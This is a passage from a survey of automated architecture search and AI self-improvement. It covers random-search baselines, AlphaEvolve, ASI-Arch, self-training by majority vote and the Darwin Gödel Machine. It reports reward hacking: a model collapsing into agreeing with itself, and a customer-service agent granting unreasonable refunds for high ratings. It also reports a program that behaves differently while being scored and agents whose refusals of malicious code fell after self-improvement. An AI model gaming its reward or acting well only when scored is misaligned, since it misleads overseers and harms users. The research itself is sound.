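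Li and Talwalkar asked how much of such progress came from the search method. They drew designs at random and stopped training the weak ones early, using about as much computation as DARTS, a leading method. Random search reached an error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS, a method of the same kind as Zoph and Le's that needs less computation. On the language task the two were almost equal. DARTS still did better than random search, but by much less than in earlier comparisons. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 recent conference papers that introduced new search methods, and none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

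Random sampling is an even weaker baseline than random search. Random search tests many designs and keeps the best, while random sampling returns a single design without testing it, as *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) explains. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) compared eight search methods with random samples from the same search spaces on five image datasets, using the same training for both. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the designs found by search were worse on average than the random ones.

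On CIFAR-10, searching improved accuracy by at most 0.69 percentage points. Changing the training recipe, for example by training longer and hiding patches of the images, improved it by more than 3 points. With the best recipe, one of eight random designs reached 98.15% accuracy, 0.25 points below the best published result.

### Why a narrow search space flatters the search

Yang and colleagues also trained 214 random designs from the DARTS search space. The designs' accuracy averaged 97.03% and ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, because the people who defined the space had already excluded the bad designs. Any method that picks from this space will therefore reach about 97%, and it will look successful compared with a hand-designed network at 95% even if it picks at random.

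In this space, the system chooses the operations inside a small block, and people arrange copies of the block into a network. When Yang and colleagues replaced the available operations with inferior ones, average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. Most of the network's quality seems to come from the arrangement, which the search could not change.

A narrow search space also makes it hard to tell which design is best. The researchers trained each of 32 designs twice, with different random seeds. Accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average between the two runs, and about a quarter of all pairs of designs switched order. If a search in such a space trains each design only once, its ranking depends partly on the random seeds.

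### How a search overfits its validation set

A search that uses the same validation images thousands of times will favour designs that happen to do well on those images.

Suppose a search tries 12,800 designs, as Zoph and Le's did, and every one of them would classify exactly 95% of new images correctly. On 5,000 validation images, each design's measured accuracy varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 5,000), or 0.31 percentage points. The search keeps the highest score. If the designs make independent errors, the expected result depends on how many it tries:

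| Designs tried | Expected validation accuracy of the winner | True accuracy of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 95% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 95% |
| 100 | 95.8% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 96.0% | 95% |
| 12,800 | 96.2% | 95% |

If every design in a search had a true accuracy of about 95%, the best score so far would still rise throughout the search, because some designs would score higher by luck. On 5,000 fresh images, the winner would score about 95%. The effect of luck is usually smaller in practice, because networks tend to fail on the same difficult images. If the designs differ in true accuracy, some of the winner's lead is real. When true accuracy varies between designs as much as the noise in their scores does, on average half of the lead is real and half is luck. Zoph and Le avoided reporting this luck as progress by measuring the winner on separate test images.

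*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) found the same effect in searches for scaffolds. A language model wrote candidate scaffolds for solving competition mathematics problems, and each search kept the candidate with the best validation score. On the following year's competition, the winners' accuracy fell by more than 10%. The new problems were probably harder, but a simple hand-designed scaffold, which asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer, lost only about 5% and beat all the winners. The winners also scored lower on the original problems when they were rerun ten times instead of three. Retesting the leading candidates before choosing between them produced a scaffold about as good as taking the most common of ten answers.

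### Evolving an algorithm from basic operations

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to remove most of the human design from the search space. Each candidate is a program with three parts. Setup prepares the memory, Predict produces an answer for an example, and Learn changes the memory after the program receives the correct answer. The programs combine 65 mathematical operations that people typically learn by the end of high school. These operations don't include derivatives or any machine-learning concepts.

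The search starts with a population of empty programs. It repeatedly picks a few programs at random, copies the one with the best score, makes a random change to the copy and deletes the oldest program in the population. Good programs are so rare that the search method matters. Even for fitting a simple linear relationship, only about one random program in 10 million beat a standard hand-written one, and this evolutionary search was five times as efficient as random search. On nonlinear tasks, random search found no solution.

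For the nonlinear tasks, a "teacher" network with random weights produced the correct answers. When the search scored programs on a single teacher, evolution produced a program with that teacher's weights written into its code. When it scored them on up to 100 teachers with different weights, memorising one set no longer worked, and evolution produced backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each weight should change to reduce the error. The researchers had made this easier by allowing only the operations that such a network needs.

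A harder test gave the search almost the full list of operations and scored programs on how well they told apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The best program classified 84.1% of unseen test images correctly, compared with 82.2% for a two-layer network trained by backpropagation and tuned with the same total computation. It also led by 0.4 to 3 percentage points on three other image datasets. The program adjusted its weights in steps of a standard size and, much like a known averaging technique, added up the weights from all stages of training.

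The search also adapted programs to their training conditions. When training had to be quick, the programs from all 30 runs lowered the learning rate over time, compared with 3 of 30 when training could take longer.

All these techniques, or close relatives of them, were already known, and the search space could not express several methods that modern networks depend on. Some of the programs also did not work on other tasks without manual changes. They calculated their learning rate with an expression that happened to give a good value only on the search tasks, and the researchers had to find and replace these lines by hand.

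### AlphaEvolve

Random edits break most programs, whereas a language model can propose edits that make sense. AlphaEvolve, a system built at Google DeepMind (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), uses Gemini models to propose edits. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores the result. In each round, the system takes earlier programs and their scores from a database, asks a model for changes, runs the new program and stores it with its score. A fast model makes most of the proposals, and a stronger model occasionally makes better ones.

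AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement for this case in 56 years. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time.

One of AlphaEvolve's engineering tasks was to speed up the training of Gemini itself. During training, Google's chips multiply very large matrices, which the code first divides into tiles. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule for choosing the tile sizes. The team used half of the matrix shapes it had collected to guide the search and the other half to test the result. The new rule made the operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

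These two figures imply that the operation took up about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. A shorter training run makes the next Gemini cheaper to train, but the model would get better at proposing programs only if Google spent the saved time on more training, and 1% more would probably make little difference. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that each round of feedback takes months. They suggest training future models on AlphaEvolve's results, which could more directly improve the model that proposes programs.

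Google has since used the system much more widely. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the system helped design new chips and that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Kohli, of Google DeepMind, calls such programs "self-improving algorithms", although Gemini makes the improvements.

### Checks against simpler methods

Gideoni and colleagues tested whether evolution adds much to what a language model can do alone. One baseline asks the model for many separate programs and keeps the best. The other shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, whatever their scores. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so they used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system, and gave each method $20 per problem. Across nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, the second baseline matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six and AlphaEvolve's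 published results on four. The comparison is rough because the team ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, but the baselines also did well on programming contests and machine-learning competitions.

How people set up the problem mattered more. For one inequality, where a smaller bound is better, AlphaEvolve and all the tested methods improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, all the methods they ran reached 0.3482, a further gain about 20 times as large. Expert advice in the prompt mattered too. ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in all three runs with the advice and in one of three without it.

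In Novikov and colleagues' own tests, however, AlphaEvolve did worse without evolution on both problems they examined. One was the kissing problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593 spheres, while neither of Gideoni and colleagues' baselines exceeded 438. Evolution may be worthwhile on problems that need a long series of improvements, although AlphaEvolve probably also had a much larger budget than the baselines. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another open system, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

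Language models can also do worse than classical search methods. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compares the two on *autoresearch*, a project in which an agent edits the code that trains a small language model. With a fixed list of settings to tune, classical methods consistently beat the language-model agents. Letting the agents rewrite the code narrowed the gap but did not close it, even with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The agents had trouble keeping track of the results of earlier trials. The best performer was a hybrid in which a language model proposed some of the trials and a classical method proposed the rest, even when the language model was very small.

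### ASI-Arch and its claims

In July 2025, a group in Shanghai announced that the system ASI-Arch had discovered more than a hundred new architectures on its own. The group called the system artificial superintelligence for AI research and compared its results to a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo. *ASI-ARCH does this hold up*, an online critique, accepted the engineering as real but called the system a "very fast, very expensive grad-student simulator". A later version of the ASI-Arch paper, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), has a plainer title and more tests.

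The system looks for forms of *linear attention*. A standard language model compares each word with every earlier one, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier words, so the computation grows in proportion to the length. One language-model agent proposes a design and writes the code, another trains the network, and a third analyses the results. The agents can consult notes on about 100 research papers.

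ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments, testing designs on very small models. About three-quarters of the designs (1,350) beat DeltaNet, the human design from which the search started, so this first test was easy to pass. The team tested about 150 of these at a larger size, counted 105 as better than the best existing designs, and trained five at 1.3 billion parameters.

The five scored an average of 0.56 points higher than DeltaNet across 14 benchmarks, about 1.6 times the lead over DeltaNet of Mamba2, a strong human design. The best of them led by 0.97 points, nearly three times Mamba2's lead, but that compares the best of five with a single rival. Every model was trained on the same amount of text, but the five were slower to train. In the time that each took, DeltaNet could have processed between a fifth and a half more text.

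The five models led DeltaNet by 0.77 points on the benchmarks that had guided the search and by 0.29 on six new ones. The smaller lead could mean that the search overfitted, but the new benchmarks may also suit DeltaNet better, since Mamba2, which the search did not select, fell from 0.71 points ahead of DeltaNet to 0.13 behind. Another experiment gives better evidence of transfer. The system turned its findings into design rules and applied them to three other types of model. All three improved, one by 2.05 points and the others by 0.35 or less.

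Most of the ideas were not new. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace the origin of each design component. In the 105 successful designs, it attributed 49% of the components to the research notes, 45% to the system's own earlier results and 7% to original ideas.

Later projects give the search more freedom. *EvoTreeNAD* (2026) describes a system that needs neither a starting architecture nor a search space specified by hand. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) applies teams of agents to the problem ASI-Arch addressed.

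### Better products or better searchers?

All of these systems found products that scored well. To show that the systems also got better at making improvements, researchers would have to run a swap test between an early and a late version of the same searcher. In most cases the two versions would hardly differ.

| System | What it produces | What changes in the searcher |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's controller | Network designs | The controller's parameters |
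| AutoML-Zero | Learning algorithms | Only the population of programs |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs | The database of programs, and the prompts |
| ASI-Arch | Linear-attention designs | The store of results and analyses |

Zoph and Le's controller learned to search better, but it learned this for one search space and one set of images. The rule that trained it stayed the same. Real and colleagues say explicitly that they dropped an older goal of finding programs that improve themselves.

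AlphaEvolve comes closest to changing its own method. It can prompt the language model for better instructions and evolve these alongside the programs, which improved its results on matrix multiplication. However, the improvement applies to the task at hand, and the procedure for evolving the instructions does not change.

The number of successful designs ASI-Arch found rose at a nearly constant rate throughout the search, as it would if each new proposal had the same chance of success. Its agents read the analyses of earlier experiments, and if this had made them better at designing, they should have found successful designs faster over time. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the system rejected proposals that resembled earlier ones, which may have made later successes harder to find. None of the discoveries went into the models that ran the search, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1.

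The 1% saving in Gemini's training time is the only case here in which the result of a search was used to train the model that ran the search. The gain was in speed, not capability, and one small gain is too little to show whether such gains would compound.

### Why reward hacking looks like overfitting here

The searches above keep whichever designs score highest. A design can score higher than it deserves without any intent to cheat, mainly because it happens to suit the validation data or because a flaw in the scoring code rewards it.

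Such gaps can be tiny. One of AlphaEvolve's problems is to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. Suppose the checking code allows overlaps of up to 0.00001 to account for rounding. A program could then add 0.000005 to every radius and raise the total by 0.00013, which is more than the difference between AlphaEvolve's and ShinkaEvolve's best results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding constraints and rewards that would steer it towards valid solutions.

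Architecture search scores a language model on how well it predicts the next word, so a faulty design that lets information flow back from later words can score well by copying the answer. ASI-Arch discards any network whose loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's. A leak that lowered the loss by 5% would pass this filter, and only a review of the code could catch it at that stage. For designs that reach the second stage, the system changes the later words and checks that the network's internal state for the earlier words stays the same.

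A third of ASI-Arch's score is more subjective, because it comes from a language model that judges each design's novelty and elegance. The other two parts levelled off later in the search, as intended, which gave the judge more influence. The judge's ratings kept rising, which could mean that the designs were improving or only that they were matching the model's preferences more closely.

Reward tampering requires access to the evaluator, which most of these candidates did not have. AutoML-Zero's programs could act only on their own small memory, but one of them still behaved differently during validation. After each prediction, it replaced its current weights with the sum of all its past weights, and its Learn function switched them back. Validation never calls Learn, so the summed weights stayed in place. This was harmless because the summed weights also gave better predictions on new images.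 But another program could use the same difference to behave well only while being scored. Code from a language model can do far more than these small programs, including reading and writing files, unless the people who run the search prevent it.

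## Experiments with language models trained on their own outputs and judgements

ASI-Arch stored its discoveries in a database, and the language models that proposed them stayed the same. Researchers can also train a language model on its own outputs. The model writes several answers to each question, and in some systems it writes the questions too. An evaluator scores the answers, training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, and the updated model starts the next round.

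*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) sorts these loops by the source of the score. In some loops, a program outside the model checks each answer, for example by running code or verifying a proof line by line. This works best when answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the integral of a complicated function takes skill, but a computer can test a proposed solution by comparing numbers at a few points. In other loops, the model scores its own answers, based on how confident it is in an answer or how often it gives the same one.

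STaR (2022) trained a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning led to the known answer. When the model couldn't solve a problem, it could look at the answer and write reasoning that led to it, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Also in 2022, Jiaxin Huang and colleagues trained a model without known answers, using the answers it gave most often. Weizhe Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding language models (2024) graded their own responses and learned from the grades. Most of these early experiments ran for only a few rounds.

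More recent systems also generate the questions. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes Absolute Zero, in which one model alternates between writing coding tasks and solving them. A Python interpreter checks both the tasks and the solutions. The model is rewarded more for tasks it can learn from and for correct solutions. R-Zero uses one model to write questions and another to solve them, with no interpreter. It treats the solver's most common answer as correct and rewards the question writer most when the solver is about 50% confident.

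### Where the gains could come from

An interpreter gives the model information it did not have, but if a model learns only from its own judgements, the source of any improvement is less obvious.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, look for it in the difference between writing an answer and judging one. A model may write a wrong answer and still recognise that it is wrong. They define the *generation-verification gap* as

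gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

where f is the model that writes the answers, g is the model that judges them, and J is the average quality of the answers. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. Suppose it writes 100 answers, 60 of them right, and accepts 45 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. Of the 65 accepted answers, 69% are right, so the gap is 9 percentage points. If it accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero, and training on the accepted answers would teach it nothing about which answers are correct.

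Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of open models, using 128 answers to each question. On mathematics problems, some of the smallest models had no gap under almost any method of judging. With some methods, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with the computation used in pre-training. On factual questions, the gap stayed below one point at every model size, probably because a model that hasn't learned a fact can't check it either. Most models had no gap on small sudoku puzzles, even though these are much easier to check than to solve. However, a model with 72 billion parameters, which solved only 9% of the puzzles, had a gap of 17 points.

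When the team repeated the loop on school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at every model size from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. Two models' accuracy rose by more than the gap could explain, because the first round had also taught them to use the required answer format.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, start from the objection that a model cannot gain information by training on its own outputs. They reply that training can make knowledge it already has easier to use. A model can quickly calculate how probable it finds a complete answer, but finding the most probable of all possible answers may take an impractical amount of searching. They define *sharpening* as any process that shifts a model towards answers with a high self-reward, r_self, which is a score calculated from the starting model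 alone. For a question x, a fully sharpened model gives

the answer y with the highest r_self(y | x; starting model).

The simplest self-reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gives its answer. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At a moderate setting, one of the training methods that Huang and colleagues analyse would square these numbers and rescale them to 78%, 20% and 2%. This helps if the more probable answers are more often right. In tests on six tasks and seven models, choosing the most probable of 50 sampled answers often did better than building one answer from the likeliest word at each step. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers can build this benefit into the model if good answers are probable enough to appear among the samples.

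The two accounts are compatible because sharpening happens whether or not the model's choices are good, while the gap measures how much those choices help. Researchers need the true answers to measure the gap.

Majority voting makes this easy to see. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model answers it 25 times. If each attempt is independently right with probability p, the vote is right with probability

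Σ C(25, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(25−k), summed over k from 13 to 25.

The vote is right about 85% of the time if p is 60%, but only about 15% of the time if p is 40%. Training then rewards whichever answer won the vote.

He and colleagues calculate what such training does to an answer that starts with a share p of the attempts and keeps winning. If each round ran until it could gain no more, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model, the new share would be

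p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, an answer's share rises from 60% to 80%, then 92%, then 97%. If that answer is wrong, the right answer's share falls from 40% to 20%, then 8%, then 3%. Real training moves only part of this distance at each step, but He and colleagues prove that the share still approaches 100% if the same answer keeps winning and each update increases its share. On a test where the right answer starts at 60% for half the questions and 40% for the other half, the model would be right half the time both before and after training, but much more certain of its answers afterward.

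R-Zero rewards its question writer most for questions on which the solver's answers disagree, and a majority vote among those answers is probably least reliable on such questions. Absolute Zero does not have this problem, because a code interpreter checks hard tasks as reliably as easy ones.

### Improvement followed by collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran a voting loop for much longer than the early projects did. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. At each step, the model answered 16 problems 32 times each, and an answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer to its problem and 0 otherwise. For comparison, they also trained the same model on the true answers. They tested the resulting models on competition problems that were not in the training sets.

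With each of three training sets, the self-trained model at its best was about twice as accurate as the starting model. With two of the sets, training by voting worked about as well as training on the true answers. With the third, a difficult collection called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three-quarters of the level that training on true answers eventually reached, then collapsed just as the reward rose sharply. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Because all its attempts agreed, they all earned the full reward. Longer training on one of the easier sets also ended in collapse.

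This is a clear case of reward hacking. Agreement was the proxy for correctness, and the model learned to agree with itself without solving anything. It did not tamper with the code that counted the votes, and did not need to, because it supplied both the votes and the answers.

Shafayat and colleagues tried several remedies. Known answers to 1% of the DAPO problems were enough to show when to stop training. Taking the votes from a frozen copy of the starting model kept training stable and reached similar accuracy. Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse and did about as well as training on true answers to the whole set. The team could identify the easy problems without knowing the answers by checking how strongly the model's attempts agreed.

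The collapse need not damage the model's other skills. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that models that had collapsed under majority voting in mathematics scored about the same as before on tests of coding and general knowledge. They had learned to put a consistent wrong answer in the final answer box, while most of the reasoning before it stayed orderly.

He and colleagues tested whether better settings would prevent collapse. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on five kinds of self-assigned reward and varied four settings, including the number of attempts at each problem. Nearly every combination eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The reward affected how the model failed. Rewarding answers with a high total probability made them too short, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty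 per word made the model repeat itself.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that other models fared no better. Only a model specialised in mathematics stayed stable through long training on self-assigned rewards, and only when majority voting determined those rewards. When rewarded for its own confidence, it collapsed after about 200 steps. Shafayat and colleagues also used a model specialised in mathematics, so their early gains may be larger than most models would achieve.

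In preliminary experiments with outside checks, He and colleagues found continued improvement without this pattern. They point out that a compiler does not become a weaker checker as the model improves. A compiler can still miss errors it was not designed to catch.

### Can a model get beyond where it started?

If training only reinforced a model's majority answer to each problem, the model could never do better than its initial majority vote. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with confidence as the reward, it became surer of the answer it already preferred on 22 of them. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two of the others and from right to wrong on one.

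However, training on one problem also changes how the model answers others. He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems for which its highest-scoring attempts were mostly wrong. It then began to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each update combines the results from many problems, and in typical batches a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. Wrong labels therefore do little harm if their effects point in unrelated directions and cancel out, while correct labels tend to push the model the same way.

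They tested this by corrupting the labels. Flipping about 20% of them at random left the average direction of the update unchanged. When they flipped the same share by a rule based on answer length, the match with the correct direction fell to 0.29, where 1 is a perfect match. At 31% it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly the wrong way. The two-answer example above treats each question separately, so it exaggerates the harm of a wrong vote when the model's mistakes have little in common and cancel out across questions. Shared mistakes, such as a common misconception, would not cancel.

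Wilson and colleagues also followed a training run. At the start, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in a separate test. After 20 steps of voting it was right on 13 of these, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would change. Voting can therefore correct some of a model's mistakes, but it doesn't replace true answers:

| Accuracy on 500 test problems | Before training | After voting | After training on true answers |
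|---|---|---|---|
| Most common of 64 answers | 74.7% | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| Gain for a single answer | – | 23.7 points | 26.2 points |

The model mostly learned from voting to give answers in one attempt that had previously taken many attempts and a vote. The run was also short and used a Qwen model, and Qwen models can improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness.

A stricter test is whether training lets a model solve problems that it could not solve before in any number of attempts. Song and colleagues found that over successive rounds of training, the chance that at least one of a few attempts was right went up, but the chance that at least one of many was right went down. The model was probably losing correct answers that it had given only rarely. None of these experiments establishes that self-judged training extends the range of problems a model can solve with enough attempts.

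It is also unclear whether the model gets better at improving itself. Its judgements might improve along with its answers, which would make the process recursive. The shrinking gap is evidence against this, and so is Shafayat and colleagues' finding that votes from a frozen model worked about as well as fresh ones. Wilson and colleagues, however, found that frozen votes were almost as accurate as fresh ones but moved the model much less in the right direction. Training copies of the same starting model, some with an early judge and others with a late one, would help to answer the question.

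### Safety after self-improvement

A model can become less safe while getting better at its tasks. Shao and colleagues tested agents before and after the agents revised their own weights, memory or workflow (the sequence of steps in the scaffold). One test consists of 160 requests for malicious code, which a safe agent should refuse.

| What changed | System | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
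| Weights | Absolute Zero, 7-billion-parameter coding model | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights | Absolute Zero, 14-billion-parameter coding model | 32.5% | 5.0% |
| Memory | SE-Agent, a coding agent | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | AFlow, which searches for better workflows | 36.3% | 5.6% |

On a broader set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe responses from four Absolute Zero models fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. Shao and colleagues also repeated the training of two models and tested them every 10 steps for 200 steps. Safety declined gradually, even though the tasks the models set themselves contained nothing openly harmful.

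AFlow declined for a more specific reason. After 20 rounds of selection for coding scores, its best workflow generated three solutions and tended to choose the most detailed one. For a malicious request, that could mean choosing a working attack over a harmless imitation.

The experiments on tool use found that agents are careless with tools, but did not compare the agents with earlier versions of themselves. In 25 test cases, agents created a tool for one task and then reused it for a riskier one. Averaged across eight models, they acted unsafely in about two-thirds of cases. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in public software projects, the most cautious model refused only 7% of the projects. It refused 69% when instructed to assess whether each project was safe.

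Even the before-and-after comparisons don't show how much of the decline in refusals comes from self-improvement. Absolute Zero's models had a lot of extra training on code, and ordinary training on tasks written by people might have weakened their refusals just as much. To find out, researchers would need to train a matching copy on tasks written by people.

### Measuring drift

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a Goal Drift Index to measure change during a loop, so that a developer can stop it before it goes wrong. They tested it with Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthful answering. The system scores the model's answer, turns the result into a new prompt and asks the model to try again, for up to 20 cycles. They describe no training of the weights, so the experiment mainly concerns repeated revision of answers. Quality scores rose by 18.3% on code,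 16.8% on mathematics and 3.8% on truthfulness.

The index compares later answers with the first one:

drift = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

The meaning term is the distance between the two answers' embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their content. The distribution term compares the spread of recent embeddings with that of the early ones. The structure term covers features such as length and number of lines, and the vocabulary term covers word frequency. Sahoo and colleagues set the weights and a warning threshold of 0.44 using answers that people had labelled for drift. The average score stayed between 0.32 and 0.35 in all three fields, and they concluded that the system had preserved the model's alignment with its intended goals.

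That conclusion is too strong, because the index measures changes in text. If a model replaces a wrong two-line answer with a correct ten-line one, it gets the highest possible score for change in length, although it is still trying to solve the same problem. A model that had acquired a harmful goal but wrote in the same style could score close to zero. The results also suggest that the index does not track rule violations well. All 170 violations of the rules that Sahoo and colleagues set occurred in the truthfulness tasks, and 91 of them were fabrications. Average drift in those tasks was 0.354, hardly higher than the 0.330 in mathematics, where there were no violations.

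Low drift is likely by design, because the system stops a run when the index passes its threshold. Sahoo and colleagues also report no runs without the safeguards, so their results cannot show what difference the safeguards made.

Some of the figures also conflict. The paper gives the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5% and 91.5%. It defines a ratio of quality gained to drift and reports 0.599 for truthfulness, but dividing the average gain of 0.026 by the average drift of 0.354 gives about 0.07. An average of separate ratios can differ from a ratio of averages, but such a large difference needs an explanation.

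Refusal tests like those of Shao and colleagues are a better guide because they measure behavior that designers care about, but they do not show why the behavior changed.

### Forgotten training or a new goal

Most of Shao and colleagues' tests involve a harmful request or a hidden danger. They are therefore much better at detecting lost caution, such as an agent carrying out harmful requests after losing its safety training, than at detecting a new goal, which an agent would pursue even when nobody asked.

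One of their agents operates a computer by looking at the screen. Before self-training, it refused to put a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, and it avoided phishing sites. Afterwards, it made the video and clicked on the sites. Shao and colleagues call this "catastrophic forgetting", a known effect in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. In one Absolute Zero model, the share of safe responses had fallen from 64% to 59.5%, and they brought it back to about 63% with a short round of safety training. This partial recovery is consistent with forgetting, but the model was a base model, released before the usual safety training, so it may have had little of that training to forget.

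SE-Agent's weights never changed, so forgetting cannot explain its decline. It had only added notes on successful strategies to its memory, and its context included those notes when it answered the malicious requests. When Shao and colleagues told it to treat the notes as reference material and make its own decision, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%.

The case that looks most like a new goal is a simulated customer-service agent that remembered which of its actions had earned high ratings. Between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as a way to earn ratings. In related tests with researcher-written histories, leading models chose the highly rated action over the user's or the company's interests in more than 60% of cases, but never did so without the histories. This is reward hacking, with customer ratings as the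 proxy. To show goal change, researchers would have to clear the agent's memory, give it an unrelated job and find that it still put approval ahead of the work.

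## Experiments with coding agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search in which coding agents edit copies of their own scaffolds. The edited copies are scored on programming tests, with no proof required that an edit is an improvement. Later projects have changed how the search chooses agents, which parts of themselves the agents can edit, and how researchers check the scores.

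### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The system keeps an archive of agents, which starts with only one. That agent consists of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, and two simple tools. One runs commands, and the other can view a file or overwrite it completely. The search runs for 80 iterations, and each produces one new agent:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
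2. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and describes it as a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent makes that change in a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

About half of the new agents passed the last step when the team ran the search on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects.

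An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its children that can edit code. For example, an agent that solves half of the tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. An agent that solves only 30% but has no children gets a weight of 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. This matters because a change that lowers the score can make a later improvement possible. On the path to the best SWE-bench agent, the score fell below the parent's twice.

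Testing is expensive, so the system tests each new agent in stages. The agent first attempts 10 tasks, then 50 more if it can edit code. On SWE-bench, an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the top two attempts another 140. Even so, one run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

An agent can rewrite its tools, prompts and workflow but not the language models, the tests, the archive or the rule for choosing parents, so the outer loop stays the same.

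### What the agents gained

The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. The team ran a separate search on Polyglot, a benchmark of mostly single-file exercises in several programming languages, with OpenAI's o3-mini solving the tasks. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. A smaller gain on the full benchmark is expected when agents are selected on a few dozen tasks. The SWE-bench result also comes from tasks used in the search, but luck could not explain a gain of 30 points, because on 200 tasks chance moves a score near 50% by about 3.5 points in either direction.

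A human engineer might have made some of the same changes. Agents gave themselves tools for viewing part of a file and replacing a single passage. They also began to attempt a task several times and have a language model choose the best solution. Repeated attempts use more computation, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run than the first one. Part of the gain may therefore come from spending more on each task, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

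o1 could also have leaked hints about the benchmark's private tests to the agents. Its prompt included the private tests for the failed task, which the agent could not see when solving it. The team read the logs and code changes and found no sign that agents had memorised answers.

To find out which parts of the search mattered, the team removed or changed them one at a time:

| Version of the search | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
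|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive: the latest working agent edits itself | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Without the archive, the search achieved almost nothing, because one bad edit damaged every later agent. When the starting agent made every edit, the search gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full search. Most of the improvement therefore did not require the agent making the edits to improve.

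The remaining 10 or 11 points are evidence that better agents also made better edits. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a difference of 10 points is probably not just variation between runs. But the SWE-bench run without self-improvement cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full system. The improved editors also worked on different agents from those the starting agent edited, so the comparison is not a swap test.

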